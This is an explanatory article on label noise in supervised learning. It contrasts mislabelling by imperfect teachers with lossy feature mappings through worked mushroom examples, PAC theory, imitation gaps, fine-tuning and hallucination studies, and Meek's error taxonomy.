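# Label noise in supervised learning: imperfect teachers and lossy feature mappings

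## What is label noise, and where does it come from?

Label noise is error in the answers a machine-learning algorithm learns from. In supervised learning, the algorithm receives examples, each paired with an answer called its *label*, and searches for a rule that will give the right answer in new cases. A hospital might pair gene readings with diagnoses, or a bank might label transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. Real labels are less reliable than in the simplest theory, where every label is correct. Some are wrong because the person or program that supplied them made a mistake. Others are correct but appear inconsistent because the description given to the algorithm leaves out the detail that determined them.

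### Objects, teachers and features

Suppose someone wants a program that labels a mushroom x as 1 if it is poisonous and 0 if it is edible. The *target concept*, c*, is the rule that gives every mushroom its correct label, c*(x), even if nobody knows what that label is. A *teacher*, such as a mycologist, a paid amateur, or another program, supplies the labels for training. The teacher's label, y, usually equals c*(x), but not always.

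The algorithm receives only a description of each mushroom, such as the colour of its cap, the height of its stem and its smell. The *feature mapping* φ is the function that turns the mushroom x into the description φ(x). Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, defines a single feature as a function from objects to numbers. Several features together place each object at a point in space, and the algorithm learns a rule about points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of a papaya described by its colour and softness. Many authors then treat the description as the object. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes an instance as a list of attributes. This is harmless as long as the list contains everything that matters, but it may not, so it is useful to distinguish x from φ(x).

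The *training set* is a list of m pairs (φ(x), y). The mushrooms in it are usually assumed to come independently from one fixed distribution D, which gives the frequency of each sort of mushroom in the wood. The algorithm picks its rule, or *hypothesis*, from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can express. One simple class contains every rule of the form "poisonous if it has this feature, or that one, or that one". With ten yes-or-no features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, including "poisonous if it smells foul" and the rule that lists no features and classifies every mushroom as edible.

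### Clean risk and noisy risk

A hypothesis h has two error rates, and much of the subject concerns the gap between them:

- clean risk = Pr( h(φ(x)) ≠ c*(x) ), the rate at which h gets mushrooms wrong;
- noisy risk = Pr( h(φ(x)) ≠ y ), the rate at which h disagrees with the teacher.

Diochnos uses "risk" only for the clean quantity and calls the noisy one a "disagreement rate". The second term is a good reminder that a hypothesis may be right to disagree with a faulty teacher. Someone deciding which mushrooms to eat cares about clean risk, but the algorithm can only count disagreements with the labels it has. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the hypothesis with the fewest such disagreements.

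Whether that strategy works depends on how the teacher errs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous, and all 100 smell foul. A careless teacher mislabels 5% of each kind, calling 5 poisonous mushrooms edible and 45 edible ones poisonous. The *noise rate* η, the probability that a label is flipped, is 0.05. An optimistic teacher labels every edible mushroom correctly but calls 60 of the 100 poisonous ones edible. Here the noise rate differs by class, with η₊ = 0.6 for the truly positive (poisonous) objects and η₋ = 0 for the truly negative ones.

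| Hypothesis | Wrong about the mushroom | Disagrees with careless teacher | Disagrees with optimistic teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous if it smells foul | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Everything is edible | 100 | 140 | 40 |

The two teachers make nearly the same number of mistakes, 50 and 60. Empirical risk minimisation still selects the true rule when it uses the careless teacher's labels, but with the optimistic teacher's labels it selects the rule that poisons people. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

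Wrong labels also make counts inaccurate. The careless teacher's "poisonous" pile holds 140 mushrooms when it should hold 100. Frénay and Kabán point out in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that this matters particularly in medicine, where studies often measure how common a disease is.

### What "probably approximately correct" learning promises

No finite sample can guarantee a perfect rule. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker goal, now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. For every target concept in a given class and every distribution D, the algorithm must return a hypothesis with clean risk below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. In Diochnos's version, the number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of features and the size of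 the target rule. An *efficient* algorithm's running time must also be polynomial in these quantities.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain the parameters ε and δ with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight. The official will settle for being right 80% of the time, so ε = 0.2, and wants to be 98% sure that one period of training will achieve this, so δ = 0.02. Because ε limits the error rate over all travellers, an official who lets everyone through would meet this limit without any training if fewer than one traveller in five were a smuggler.

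When the labels are correct and the class contains N rules, one of them true, a simple procedure finds a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Collect m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples and return any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm) = δ/N. There are at most N − 1 such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is below δ. With the customs official's ε and δ, the 1,024 mushroom rules require 55 examples. Doubling the number of features to twenty gives about a million rules but requires only 89 examples. Deciding which mushrooms to eat calls for a much smaller ε, and at 1% the ten-feature problem requires 1,085 examples.

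Angluin and Laird note that a single wrong label from the teacher can leave no rule in the class that agrees with every example, in which case the procedure has nothing to return. Empirical risk minimisation can still return a rule, since some rule always has the fewest disagreements, but the case of the optimistic teacher shows that this rule may be wrong.

### A wrong label and a missing smell

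Of the 1,000 mushrooms in the wood, 400 are white. The 100 poisonous ones are all white and smell foul, and the other 300 white ones are edible and smell pleasant.

In one version of the training data, each record contains the mushroom's colour and smell, and the careless teacher supplies the labels. The teacher labels 95 of the 100 foul-smelling mushrooms "poisonous" and wrongly labels the other 5 "edible". The correct label is still a function of the recorded features, because the rule g, "poisonous if it smells foul", satisfies c*(x) = g(φ(x)) for every mushroom x.

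In another version, the teacher labels every mushroom correctly, but the record includes colour and not smell. As a result, 300 edible and 100 poisonous white mushrooms have identical descriptions. The feature mapping is *lossy*: it gives the same description to objects with different correct labels, so no rule g, however complex, can tell them apart. The lowest error rate any rule can achieve with the given features, the *Bayes error*, is 100 in 1,000, and the rule that achieves it calls every mushroom edible.

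The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. If the smell is recorded, more examples or a more careful teacher can bring the algorithm closer to the truth, at least if the mistakes are scattered like the careless teacher's. If it isn't, more examples only confirm more precisely that a quarter of white mushrooms are poisonous, without identifying which ones. Fixing this requires a new measurement, and money spent on better labels is wasted. Even when the smell is recorded and the correct answer can be computed from it, the algorithm may not find that answer, because empirical risk minimisation still fails with the optimistic teacher.

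Definitions of noise differ on whether it includes missing features as well as wrong labels. The survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) reserves "label noise" for observed labels that are incorrect, but also quotes an older, broader definition from R. J. Hickey, under which noise is anything that obscures the relationship between an object's features and its class. A missing feature, such as smell, fits the broader definition. Meek treats the two problems separately, as mislabelling and "feature-blindness". Learning theory often merges them. In the *agnostic* model, which Diochnos describes and then sets aside, the distribution D covers descriptions and labels together, so the same description can come with different labels and the theory doesn't need to distinguish the causes. Ben David (2024), in lecture slides, lists labels "not fully determined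 by the instance attributes" among the more realistic settings for the theory. Merging the two problems is convenient for proving theorems, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to hire a mycologist to improve the labels or buy a better sensor to improve the features.

### Other causes

Frénay and Verleysen sort the causes of wrong labels into four groups: the expert has too little information, the expert makes a mistake, the question is subjective, or an error occurs in recording or transmitting the data.

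Their examples of too little information are mostly medical. The results of some tests may be unknown, or a patient may answer the same question differently the second time. In these cases the teacher lacks the decisive feature, whether or not the algorithm lacks it too. For example, a mycologist who labels from photographs can't smell the mushrooms and might call every white one edible. If the algorithm also receives only colours, the labels look free of errors, because identical descriptions always have the same label. The rule "everything is edible" then has a noisy risk of zero and a clean risk of 10%, and nobody could detect the problem from the training set. This is an example of *systematic error*, a labelling mistake that recurs on the same kind of object and so does not average out.

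The teacher that makes labelling mistakes can be an algorithm as well as a person. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, observe that checking every label in a very large data set may cost too much, so practitioners often let an imperfect algorithm assign the labels or buy them cheaply from crowds of workers through services like Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even a large crowd's combined answer may be wrong. Automatic labelling is especially prone to systematic error. For example, a script that marks a mushroom as poisonous whenever its catalogue entry contains the word "toxic" will mislabel every mushroom described as "non-toxic".

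Label noise is harder to define for subjective questions, because the definition presupposes a target concept. Frénay and Verleysen report that experts who read electrocardiograms seldom agree on where one pattern in the trace ends and the next begins. Annotators also differed when they built the Penn Treebank, a corpus of more than 4.5 million words marked up for grammar. Unlike whether a mushroom is poisonous, whether a papaya is tasty (the label in the textbook example) may not have an answer that everybody shares. Somebody then has to choose c*, such as one person's taste or the majority's, before any label can be called wrong.

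Recording faults are probably a common cause of label noise. For example, a user might mislabel a message by clicking the wrong button in a mail program. Frénay and Verleysen cite an estimate that about 5% of the entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors when nobody takes special precautions. The figure deserves some caution because it covers every field of a database, not just the label, and the works behind it date from 1998 to 2000. Finally, people sometimes falsify labels on purpose, a possibility that Diochnos raises for security, finance and online platforms.

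### Early work

Cannings and colleagues credit the statistician Peter Lachenbruch with the first study of label noise, in 1966. He studied how mislabelled samples affect linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes with a straight boundary based on their centres, common spread and relative sizes. According to Frénay and Verleysen, he found that when both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread and there is plenty of data, mislabelling has a noticeable effect only if its rate differs between the classes.

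Cannings and colleagues add that the two classes must also be equally common, which makes the result much less reassuring. In a simulation, they made one class nine times as common as the other and flipped 30% of all labels at random. The best possible error rate was 7.0%, and the discriminant rule's error stayed visibly higher even as the sample grew. One reason is that the flips raise the apparent share of the rare class from 10% to 34%, and the method uses that share to place its boundary.

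Engineers working on pattern recognition gave label noise a lasting metaphor, the imperfect teacher. Shanmugam (1970), in the Oklahoma State University thesis *Learning to recognize patterns with an imperfect teacher*, and Shanmugam and Breipohl (1971), in *An Error Correcting Procedure for Learning with an Imperfect Teacher*, dropped the usual assumption that the teacher is always right and developed a procedure for a teacher who occasionally mislabels a pattern. A Michigan State thesis, *Nonparametric Procedures for Learning with an Imperfect Teacher*, placed the problem between supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels. Its methods required the user to know the teacher's error probabilities in advance. Gábor Lugosi was still using the metaphor in 1992, when he wrote about an "unreliable teacher".

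Angluin and Laird brought label noise into the PAC framework in 1988. In their model, a teacher flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half. They proved that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is then enough to learn, usually from a feasible number of examples, but they also showed that finding this rule can be computationally intractable. They showed how to estimate the noise rate from the data as well. The noise in their model comes only from the teacher. In their example, a customs official observes attributes that are assumed to separate smugglers from everyone else exactly. Researchers building practical systems in the same years could not make that assumption. In *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, Clark and Niblett designed their program for domains with "problems of poor description language and/or noise" and tested it on three medical classification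 tasks.

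## What does a lossy feature mapping do to the labels?

Correct labels can look inconsistent when the record omits smell, as they did for the white mushrooms. Suppose another wood holds 300 brown mushrooms and 200 red ones. The poisonous ones are again exactly those that smell foul, which here are 90 of the brown and 160 of the red. A mycologist labels them all correctly, but the record contains only colour. The learner receives a list in which brown mushrooms are labelled "edible" 70% of the time and "poisonous" 30% of the time, in no apparent order. To anyone who sees only colours, the labels look like tosses of two biased coins, one for brown and one for red, even though nothing about the mushrooms or the mycologist is random.

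### The lowest error a set of features allows

For each description z, let p(z) be the share of objects with φ(x) = z whose correct label is 1. In this wood p(brown) = 0.3 and p(red) = 0.8. A rule has to give all objects with the same description the same answer. If it answers 0 it is wrong about a share p(z) of them, and if it answers 1 it is wrong about a share 1 − p(z). The better choice errs on min(p(z), 1 − p(z)), and the average over all objects is the Bayes error:

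Bayes error = E[ min(p(z), 1 − p(z)) ].

For the colours, this comes to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. The rule that achieves this error rate labels brown mushrooms edible and red ones poisonous. It misclassifies 90 brown and 40 red mushrooms, 130 of the 500.

More examples help the learner find this rule. If the training set has 100 brown mushrooms, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that half or more of them are poisonous is at most e^(−2 × 100 × 0.2²) = e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. Once the learner has found the rule, even a million more examples would leave the error at 26%, but recording the smell would reduce it to 0.

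Dropping the colour as well would make things worse. All 500 mushrooms would then share one description, with p = 0.5 and a Bayes error of 50%. In general, a coarser mapping can never lower the Bayes error. Suppose it merges the descriptions z₁, …, zₖ into a single description w, and let qᵢ be the share of the objects in w that came from zᵢ. Then p(w) = Σ qᵢ p(zᵢ). The graph of min(p, 1 − p) is a tent that rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. It is concave, which means that the value at an average is at least the average of the values:

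min(p(w), 1 − p(w)) ≥ Σ qᵢ min(p(zᵢ), 1 − p(zᵢ)).

The left side is the lowest error rate achievable on these objects after the merger, and the right side is the lowest achievable before it. Averaging over all the merged descriptions completes the proof. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2016), in *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning*, argue more briefly that any rule that transforms the features and then predicts is also a rule on the original features, so the transformation adds no new rules.

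The tent also shows when a merger leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Its two sides are straight, so the inequality becomes an equality if all the p(zᵢ) lie on the same side of ½. Suppose 10% of light brown mushrooms and 40% of dark brown ones were poisonous. The best rule would label both shades edible, so a record that ignored the shade would have the same Bayes error, but it would lose the difference in risk between the two shades.

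Now suppose the record does include smell, but a careless teacher flips 26% of the labels at random. The lowest possible rate of disagreement with the labels is again 26%, but now 74% of the foul-smelling mushrooms are labelled "poisonous" and 74% of the others are labelled "edible", so the majority label is correct for both smells. As Diochnos explains, random flips preserve the ordering of hypotheses by their clean risk. With enough data, the learner recovers a rule that is never wrong about a mushroom, whereas the learner that sees only colours ends up with a rule that is wrong about 26% of them.

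### Probabilistic concepts

Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, developed a theory of learning for cases where objects with the same description can have different labels. A *probabilistic concept*, or p-concept, assigns each description z a probability p(z) of a positive label. The learner never observes these probabilities, only descriptions with labels of 0 or 1. One of their examples is a meteorologist who measures temperature, pressure and wind speed. The weather may be deterministic, but these measurements are too few and too inaccurate to determine whether it will rain tomorrow. The best possible forecast is therefore a probability, although the meteorologist later observes only whether it rained.

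Kearns and Schapire distinguish two goals. A good *decision rule* predicts labels with an error within ε of the Bayes error. Taking the more probable label at each description achieves the Bayes error exactly. A good *model of probability* is a function h that lies within γ of p, except on a fraction ε of objects. The second goal is harder. Rounding such an h to 0 or 1 gives a decision rule within ε + 2γ of the best, but a decision rule doesn't determine the probabilities. The best decision rule labels brown mushrooms edible whether 1% or 30% of them are poisonous, but a forager who knew the figure was 30% wouldn't eat them.

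Squared error makes it possible to check a model of probability even when nobody observes the probabilities. A hypothesis h is scored by the average of (h(z) − y)² over labelled examples. Kearns and Schapire prove that the expected score of h exceeds the expected score of p by the average of (h(z) − p(z))². In the wood, the true probabilities score 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.19. A hypothesis that gives every mushroom a 50% chance of being poisonous scores 0.25. The difference of 0.06 equals 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3², which matches the theorem. A learner with several candidate models can therefore compare their scores on a fresh sample and keep the model with the lowest score.

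With two colours, a learner can estimate p by counting. Counting doesn't work for weather, because no two days are quite the same, so the learner needs p to have some structure. Kearns and Schapire use the example of tallness, where the share of people who will call a person tall rises with that person's height. To learn any p that never decreases, their algorithm sorts the examples by height, cuts the list into many groups of equal size and predicts the share of positive labels in each group. This works because p can rise by at most 1 in total, so only a few groups can span a large change in p, and those groups contain a small share of the people.

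They also analyse hidden variables directly. A drink must be brown, fizzy and sweet to be Coke, but a drink that meets all three visible conditions might still be Pepsi. A hidden condition determines which it is. The algorithm looks for the visible conditions using only the positive examples, because every drink labelled "Coke" must meet them all. A drink labelled "not Coke" may have failed either a visible condition or the hidden one. The algorithm then estimates what fraction of the drinks that meet the visible conditions are Coke. The proof assumes that the hidden condition is independent of the visible ones. This assumption fails for the mushrooms, because red ones smell foul more often than brown ones.

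Kearns and Schapire contrast their setting with random flips, where the algorithm tries to filter out the noise and uncover a definite concept. With a lossy mapping, the learner can recover p(z) or the majority label at each z, but not c*, because the learner's data would have the same distribution whichever 90 of the 300 brown mushrooms were poisonous.

### Lost information and weak rules

A learner can also fail when its features contain everything it needs. Suppose the record lists whether a mushroom has a ring and whether it has scales, and the poisonous mushrooms are those with exactly one of the two, a pattern called exclusive-or. If the four combinations are equally common, p(z) is 0 or 1 for each of them and the Bayes error is 0. A linear rule gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and predicts "poisonous" if the total exceeds a threshold. It classifies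 mushrooms with neither feature correctly only if the threshold is at least zero, and mushrooms with one feature correctly only if each weight exceeds the threshold. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the rule misclassifies mushrooms with both features as poisonous. The best linear rule gets one of the four combinations wrong, so its error rate is 25%.

With a third feature, "has both a ring and scales", the linear rule makes no mistakes if the weights are 1, 1 and −2 and the threshold is ½. The new feature is a function of the other two, so it adds no information and the Bayes error stays at 0. McNamara and colleagues make the general point that learned features can't help an ideal learner but can let a restricted one represent the right rule.

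Whether an error comes from a poor model or a lossy mapping depends on what counts as the description. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, any trigram model gets at least half of the completions wrong. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor model, since the full sentence contains the answer. One could equally call it a lossy mapping that keeps only two words. Either way, a model that reads more of the sentence would fix the problem without new data.

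The letter-counting example is a purer case of a weak model. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters, but the count can still be recovered from the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, did so by spelling the word out and correctly counting one D.

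Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, divide the gap between a prediction and the true outcome into four parts: the model's failure to match the true function, errors in the training labels, missing or badly measured features, and genuine randomness. Only the last part is irreducible. Yan and Rahal object that textbooks often call all the error that remains with the current features "irreducible", when this is true only relative to the information somebody has measured. A learner that sees only colour cannot reduce the 26% error in the wood, but adding smell as a feature removes it.

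Yan and Rahal's formula is more useful as a checklist than as a measuring tool. It compares the current model with one trained on perfect features and perfect labels, which nobody has. It also replaces the imperfect ingredients one at a time, so the size of each part can depend on the order. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers can't know how close they are to the limit, and recommend making only tentative claims about how predictable something is.

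### Copying a better-informed teacher

A teacher often knows more than the learner, which can do more harm in tasks that involve a sequence of actions than in classification. In *imitation learning*, the labels are an expert's actions, and the learner trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions from observations, to copy them. The expert is often a program with information that the learner will lack, such as a complete map of a building. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. They prove that a learner that copies perfectly ends up with the average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to the learner. This average is the equivalent of p(z), with actions in place of labels.

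In classification, the learner can turn p(z) into the best rule its features allow, but in imitation learning, an average of expert actions may be a bad policy. Weihs and colleagues give the example of a room with N doors. The first door opens with a fixed code, which the learner could discover by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. The other doors are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A learner that copies the expert without this knowledge picks among the N − 1 unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −0.67 with four doors. The learner's best policy is to enter the code and collect 1, but the expert never does this, so the learner can't learn it from demonstrations, however many it sees.

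In a second example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the learner can see only a few steps ahead. A sensible learner walks in one direction until it sees the end, then turns round if the goal isn't there. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, left half the time and right the other half, so the copying learner chooses left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. If an end comes into view d steps from the start, the sensible learner takes d steps to see it and the random walk takes d² on average. Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the expert and the learner could see. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further.

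Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely by imitation and checks how well it reproduces the expert's choice in each situation. Where the two match closely, the learner copies the expert. Elsewhere it relies mainly on *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the policy according to the rewards received. In the room of doors, methods based on ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, against −0.59 for imitation alone and 0 for reinforcement learning alone. The team designed that task to expose the gap, so the results on standard navigation tasks are more informative, and they are mixed. In a simulated home, ADVISOR reached a given location in 88.2% of trials, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

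Later work tries to predict or limit the gap. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that uses the demonstrations and a diagram of causes and effects to determine whether imitation is feasible when the expert and the learner observe different things. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) supplements the demonstrations with prior assumptions about the reward, so that the learner can work out when to explore. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) changes the expert instead. Its analysis of language-model agents shows that extra information improves the expert's performance but makes its actions harder for the learner to reproduce. As a compromise, it proposes an expert that uses its extra information only as far as its actions stay close to those of an expert without it.

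### Language models and facts they do not know

A similar problem may arise when people write training answers for a language model. *Pretraining* first fits the model to a large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it on selected examples, such as questions with correct answers. If the writer knows a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, the answer is correct but the model can't derive it from what it has stored. John Schulman and others conjectured that training a model to copy such answers teaches it to make claims that its stored information doesn't support, an error called *hallucination*.

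Kalai and colleagues prove that even without fine-tuning, a model pretrained on error-free text makes errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Their bound depends on the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. If this share is 20% among 100 million examples, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 18% for a *calibrated* model, roughly one whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. The errors occur because other people's birthdays offer no clue to a given person's, so each birthday added to the training data helps the model answer only about that person. They are not caused by a lossy mapping, since a full name usually does determine a birthday.

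In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions not in the training data.

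The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. With longer training on an even mixture of known and unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. After training only on unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy. With either length of training, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. But it answered fewer than 60% of the test questions, so it gave fewer correct answers in total than the model trained on the original mixture.

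These results fit Schulman's conjecture, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that learning new facts damages the memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy on known facts left out of the training data fell by about 15 percentage points. They then trained models on invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If models were learning to answer regardless of what they know, both kinds should do similar harm. Losses grew with the number of facts about realistic names, but even a million facts about random codes caused almost none. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones stored in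 a similar way. When they penalised the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, the loss shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence about forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and the model used to get the question right, so the evidence doesn't show whether unfamiliar training answers also encourage guessing about things the model never knew. Work by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, suggests they do. When asked an unfamiliar question, a fine-tuned model tended to imitate the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data, much as the copying learner reproduces the expert's average action.

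In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training answer into separate claims, quizzed the original model about each one and rewrote the answer without the claims it could not consistently recall. They then asked the fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B model for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the person's Wikipedia page supported 36.0% of the model's claims, and the model declined only 4 requests. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers raised that share to 56.2%, but the model declined 252 requests. Most of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, so the filtering did reduce guessing, but it also roughly halved the number of supported claims, from 5,061 to 2,561.

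## Can a learner tell a wrong label from a missing feature?

Conflicting labels may come from an unreliable teacher or from too few features. The two problems have different remedies, but a learner can't tell which it has from the features and labels alone. It needs more evidence, for example from asking the teacher again, and even then some mistakes will go undetected.

### Four kinds of prediction error

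Meek proposed a classification that covers every wrong prediction. It applies to a particular training set, set of features and learning algorithm, and has four types:

- *Mislabelling error*: the training set contains an object whose label differs from c*(x).
- *Representation error*: no rule that the algorithm can express with these features classifies every training object correctly.
- *Learner error*: the algorithm can express such a rule, but returns one that misclassifies a training object.
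- *Boundary error*: the rule is wrong about an object outside the training set, but adding that object with its correct label and retraining would fix the mistake.

A representation error can come from a lossy feature mapping or from a weak class of rules, such as linear rules, which cannot represent exclusive-or. A learner error can happen because the algorithm stops searching too early or because the score it optimises is better for a different rule.

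These types cover every case. Suppose the trained rule is wrong about a training object. If any training label is wrong, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, the mistake is a learner error if the algorithm could have expressed a rule that fits them, and a representation error if it couldn't. Now suppose the rule is right about every training object but wrong about some other object x. Add x to the training set with its correct label and retrain. If the new rule fits the enlarged set, the mistake was a boundary error. Otherwise the new rule is wrong about an object in the enlarged set, so the argument for training objects applies.

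This proves that at least one of the four faults is present, but not that the fault caused the mistake in question. One mislabelled mushroom among 1,000 is enough to make the conclusion true, even if the prediction was wrong because the features leave out smell.

### Consistent learners

Two of the four types of error are easy to deal with. A program can detect boundary errors by retraining with the object included. It can avoid learner errors by using a *consistent* learner, which returns a rule that fits every training label whenever its class of rules contains one. (In statistics, "consistent" usually means that an estimate converges to the truth as the data grow.) If a consistent learner misclassifies a training object and every label is right, its class has no rule that fits, so the error must be a representation error.

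Meek gives two examples of consistent learners. The *nearest-neighbour* rule memorises the training set and gives each object the label of the most similar training object. *Logistic regression* turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability and chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. If some linear rule separates the two classes, scaling up its weights pushes the joint probability of all the training labels towards 1. A rule that gets one label wrong assigns that label a probability of at most ½, so it can't maximise the joint probability.

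Many practical learners are inconsistent by design. For example, a penalty on large weights can improve predictions on new objects but cause some training mistakes. Meek suggests retraining such a learner with different penalties. If reducing the penalty removes a training mistake, that mistake was a learner error.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Meek argues that the data can't separate the two remaining kinds of error, mislabelling and representation errors. The argument uses only two objects, x₁ with label 1 and x₂ with label 0, and a learner with no features to tell them apart. Every object might truly be positive, with x₂ mislabelled. Or both labels might be right, and a feature nobody has recorded equals 5 for x₁ and 7 for x₂. The training set is the same in both cases.

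More data doesn't help a learner tell a wrong label from a missing feature. Suppose 80% of the mushrooms with description z are labeled "poisonous". A perfect teacher would produce this figure if 80% of them were poisonous and the description omitted whatever distinguished the rest. A teacher who errs 20% of the time would produce it if all of them were poisonous. The two causes could also combine. If 87.5% were poisonous and the teacher mislabeled 10% of each kind, the share labeled "poisonous" would be 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8.

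If teacher error and missing features would produce the same label probabilities at every description, a sample of any size is equally probable under both explanations. A procedure that uses the sample to choose between them will therefore choose teacher error with the same probability p, whichever explanation is true. It is right with probability p when the cause is teacher error and 1 − p when the cause is missing features, so it can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

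In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) express the share of positive labels at z as the true share of positives, plus the share of false positives, minus the share of false negatives. The learner observes only the total. Estimates of a model's uncertainty don't separate the parts either. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (2024) classes both omitted features and label errors as "aleatoric" uncertainty, the kind that more examples do not reduce.

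Assumptions about the teacher can narrow the possibilities. A teacher who mislabels 20% of mushrooms, whatever their features, would label at most about 80% of any large group poisonous. If 95% of a large group with the same description are labeled poisonous, the teacher's error rate can't be 20%, provided that the rate is the same for all mushrooms.

Economists face the same difficulty when they assess human decisions. A judge who detains a defendant with a low-risk record may have misjudged the risk, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the record. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that such systematic mistakes are "untestable without further assumptions". Rambachan therefore adds assumptions, including that some characteristics, such as a defendant's past misconduct, affect a judge's forecast but not the judge's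 preferences. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, Rambachan could also bound how many detained defendants would have missed their court dates. Using these bounds and assumptions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes.

### The smallest conflict

A teacher can still resolve many conflicts by inspecting the objects, and Meek's *invalidation sets* reduce the number to inspect. An invalidation set is a smallest set of labelled examples that contains a prediction error. In practice, the teacher looks for a smallest set of labels that the learner can't reproduce in full.

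For a consistent linear learner with d features, this set has at most d + 2 examples. The bound comes from Paul Kirchberger's 1903 theorem that if no flat boundary separates two finite sets of points in d dimensions, then some d + 2 or fewer of those points can't be separated either. With one feature, three mushrooms are enough, such as an edible one with a 5 cm stem, a poisonous one with a 7 cm stem and an edible one with a 9 cm stem. With two features, the exclusive-or pattern needs all four combinations of ring and scales, because a line can separate any three. With ten features and 10,000 labelled mushrooms, the teacher has to examine at most twelve to find a fault. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) show in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* that the bound can't be improved in general, but they suspect that most sets are far smaller in practice.

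For nearest neighbour, the bound is two. This learner memorises its examples, so it fails to reproduce a label only when two objects with the same description have different labels. Its flexibility also hides wrong labels. If the record gives stem height to a hundredth of a millimetre, hardly any two mushrooms match, so nearest neighbour reproduces every label, right or wrong, and the teacher has no conflict to inspect.

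### Check the labels, then add a feature

Meek builds a teaching procedure on these sets. The teacher adds one labelled example at a time and the program retrains at once, which removes any boundary error. If the new rule disagrees with a training label, the program finds an invalidation set and the teacher checks its labels. The teacher corrects any wrong label, or adds a feature if all the labels are right. The program retrains and repeats the check until no disagreement remains, and then the teacher adds another example.

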